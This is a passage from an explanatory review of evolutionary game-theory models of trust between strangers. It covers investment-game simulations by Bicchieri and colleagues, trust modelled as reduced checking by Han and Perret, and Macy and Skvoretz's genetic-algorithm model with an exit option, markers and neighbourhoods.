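| Meetings with each investor | Trustee returns 40% | Trustee keeps, investors know only their own dealings | Trustee keeps, everyone hears at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 180 | 300 | 3 |
| Three | 540 | 300 | 3 |

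If investors know only about their own dealings, a trustee profits from keeping the money when each pair meets once, but not when each pair meets three times. If everyone hears at once what the trustee did, keeping the money is never profitable. Real news spreads more slowly, and the slower it spreads, the more people the trustee can exploit before it reaches them.

### A few rounds with each partner

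Bicchieri and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of repetition that supports trust. Their players met for a fixed number of rounds and kept the same role throughout. The three researchers wrote four rules for each role:

| Investor | Trustee |
|---|---|
| Always trust | Always return half |
| Never trust | Always keep |
| Grim: trust until the trustee keeps the money, then never again | Grim: return until the investor refuses, then always keep |
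| Hopeful: after a betrayal, refuse for one round and try again, but give up if the trustee keeps that money too | Selfish: keep until the investor refuses, then return from then on |

Combining them gives 16 strategies. The researchers chose all 16 by hand, and only the strategies' shares of the population evolved. Unlike a genetic algorithm, the simulation could not produce new strategies.

Over ten rounds, the rules earn the following, with the investor's total first. The Grim trustee is not listed because it earns the same as one who always returns:

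| Investor | Trustee always returns | Trustee always keeps | Selfish trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust | 15, 15 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| Never trust | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Grim | 15, 15 | 9, 3 | 9, 3 |
| Hopeful | 15, 15 | 8, 6 | 13, 15 |

A trustee who keeps everything gets 3 from a Grim investor in the first round and nothing after that. One who returns half gets 1.5 every round, and so earns more if the game lasts three or more rounds. If all four trustee rules are equally common, an investor does better with Grim than by never trusting when the game lasts more than two rounds, and better with Hopeful than with Grim when it lasts more than four.

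The simulations followed this pattern closely. When all strategies started with equal shares, populations ended up refusing to invest if games lasted one or two rounds. At three rounds, Grim investors with trustworthy trustee rules took over. In longer games, about 60 percent of the final population used Hopeful investor rules, 30 percent Grim and 10 percent unconditional trust, all combined with one of the two trustworthy trustee rules. When 85 percent of the population started out refusing to invest and keeping any money they received, trust did not take over until games lasted ten rounds.

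No single strategy is evolutionarily stable here. Once the dishonest trustees are gone, Hopeful, Grim and unconditional investors all earn 15, so selection doesn't favour any of them over the others. Bicchieri and colleagues conclude that a mixture of conditional strategies is stable, and that a norm of trust does not correspond to any one strategy. Strictly, any other mixture of the surviving strategies would earn just as much, so the trusting behaviour is stable but the exact shares are not. Unconditional investors survive only because the conditional players drive out the trustees who would exploit them.

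Compared with returning, the Selfish trustee gains 15 from each unconditional truster, loses 12 against Grim and breaks even against Hopeful. It therefore depends on unconditional trusters. When these made up 85 percent of the starting population, about 60 percent of the final population in long games played Hopeful as investor and Selfish as trustee.

In another version, the researchers added a small random amount to every strategy's share in each generation, so no strategy could die out. The starting shares then no longer mattered. With all 16 strategies, the two most common, both with Hopeful investors, took about 20 percent each, and players who refused and kept fell to about 1 percent.

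The outcome still depended on which strategies the researchers included. They added one conditional strategy at a time to the four unconditional ones. In games of more than three rounds, the strategy that played Grim in both roles reached 66 percent of the population, and another 23 percent always trusted and returned. When the added strategy played Grim as investor and Selfish as trustee, half of the population ended up refusing to invest.

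The choice of rules may also explain why forgiving investors did well here, although Rieskamp and Todd's evolved investors never forgave. The Selfish trustee reforms after one refusal, so Hopeful investors gain by trying again.

### Trust as less checking

In these models, trusting means investing. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* that game-theoretic models often fail to distinguish trust from cooperation, which makes trust hard to measure. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) had earlier studied the same idea, using strategies that cooperate as long as they see the other player cooperating. After a certain number of rounds of mutual cooperation, these strategies stop checking every round and check only with some probability. They can outcompete tit for tat if each check reduces a player's payoff by enough.

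For example, suppose that mutual cooperation earns 3 points a round and each check deducts 0.1. Over 100 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 290 points each. Two players who check for ten rounds and then one time in five earn about 297. A partner who starts defecting in round 11 does so for five rounds on average, including the round of the first check, and gains 10 points. If that ends cooperation, the partner loses 2 points in each of the remaining 85 rounds. Relaxed checking is therefore fairly safe in long relationships, and riskier close to the end.

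Han and colleagues expect people to rely on this kind of trust more with intelligent machines, whose behaviour is harder to verify. *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, by Perret, Han and colleagues, also models trust as reduced monitoring. This definition separates trust from cooperation more clearly than the investment game does, but the trust it describes grows out of a shared history, which strangers don't have.

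### The option to leave

Macy and Skvoretz (1998), in *The Evolution of Trust and Cooperation between Strangers*, used a genetic algorithm to search for rules that work in a single meeting. Their game was a prisoner's dilemma in which either agent could refuse to play and take a payoff at least as high as that for mutual defection. Earlier researchers had shown that the option to refuse helps cooperators who can judge strangers, but had not found a way for such judgement to evolve from a random start.

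Pfeuffer, who describes the model in a study of religion and altruism, explains what the strings of bits encoded. Agents lived in neighbourhoods and met a neighbour in some encounters and a stranger in the rest. Their genes determined whether they used any of these clues in deciding to play:

- *Projection*, the assumption that the other agent will do what they themselves intend to do, or the opposite assumption.
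- A *marker* that the other agent displays, which any agent can display whatever it intends.
- Whether the other agent is a neighbour or a stranger.

An agent that used several clues played with a probability equal to the share of clues that were favourable. Other genes determined whether it then cooperated, defected, or cooperated only with neighbours. Agents copied genes only from more successful agents they had met, and success included earlier earnings as well as the latest ones.

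If the exit payoff was higher than the payoff for mutual defection, most agents at first refused to play. Their intentions to cooperate or defect then had no effect on earnings, so the genes for those intentions could drift, as unused replies did in Hourigan and Eck's nice automata. Drift undermined cooperation among those automata, but here it allowed cooperation to start. By chance, many agents who intended to cooperate ended up in the same neighbourhood. They began to play with each other and grew richer, and strangers who met them copied their rules. Projection and markers then helped willing cooperators from different neighbourhoods find one another.

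Small neighbourhoods make the lucky start much more likely. Suppose each of 1,000 agents is equally likely to intend to cooperate or defect. If they live in 100 neighbourhoods of ten, about five neighbourhoods will have at least eight cooperators by chance. If they live in ten neighbourhoods of 100, the chance that any of them has at least 80 cooperators is less than one in a hundred million.

Defectors who cheated their own neighbours ruined only their own neighbourhood, because agents elsewhere were richer and had no reason to copy them. But when defectors displayed the cooperators' marker and cheated strangers, their neighbours copied them, other agents learned to refuse strangers, and trade between neighbourhoods stopped everywhere. Intentions could then drift again until cooperation recovered. A later review, *From Factors to Actors* (Macy, 2001), describes such a system of "telltale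 signs" as highly fragile, but much more robust when there are many small communities.

This is better evidence that trust can arise unaided than Bicchieri and colleagues' simulations provide, because the strings started at random. Still, the researchers chose to give agents markers to display and neighbourhoods to belong to. A later model by Macy also gives some reason for caution, though it was a different program from the 1998 one. Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, could not reproduce this later model, which Macy and Yoshimichi Sato published in 2002 to explain why Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do.

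Janssen (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation with strangers*, similarly combined exit and signals. Agents could withdraw from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, displayed several symbols, and learned which symbols helped predict trustworthiness. Under these conditions, they evolved to cooperate.

### Which causes are enough alone

The option to exit is not enough to sustain trust. Investors in the investment game can already refuse to invest, and in Kumar and colleagues' well-mixed populations everybody ended up refusing. In principle, trust could return if random drift made enough trustees honest. With x = 1 and r = 1/2, investing beats refusing when more than two thirds of trustees return the money. But Kumar and colleagues used no mutation, so trust could not reappear once it had died out. Bicchieri and colleagues' random additions kept bringing trusters back, but each one benefited the trustees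 who kept the money. Only about 12 percent of that population refused to invest but would have returned money as trustees.

Local interaction also gave opposite results in different models. Kumar and colleagues' agents treated everybody alike, whereas Macy and Skvoretz's could cooperate with neighbours while refusing strangers. Where local ties help, the reason may be that the same agents keep meeting. Macy describes an experiment by Michael Cohen, Rick Riolo and Axelrod in which 256 agents each played four-round prisoner's dilemmas with four partners per period. Cooperation increased greatly when agents kept the same partners from period to period, but it changed little when an agent's partners were also partners of each other. Agents imitated successful partners, so lasting ties probably brought similar strategies together. According to Macy, the agents were not cooperating because they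 would meet the same partners again.

Repetition alone supports trust in Bicchieri and colleagues' long games, but players who meet for three or more rounds are strangers only at the start. Of the causes covered here, only information supports trust in a single meeting without repeated dealings, neighbourhoods or an extra exit option, and it has to be reliable. Manapat and colleagues' informed investors know what the trustee will return, while Macy and Skvoretz's agents saw a marker that anyone could display, and trust between strangers broke down when defectors began to copy it.
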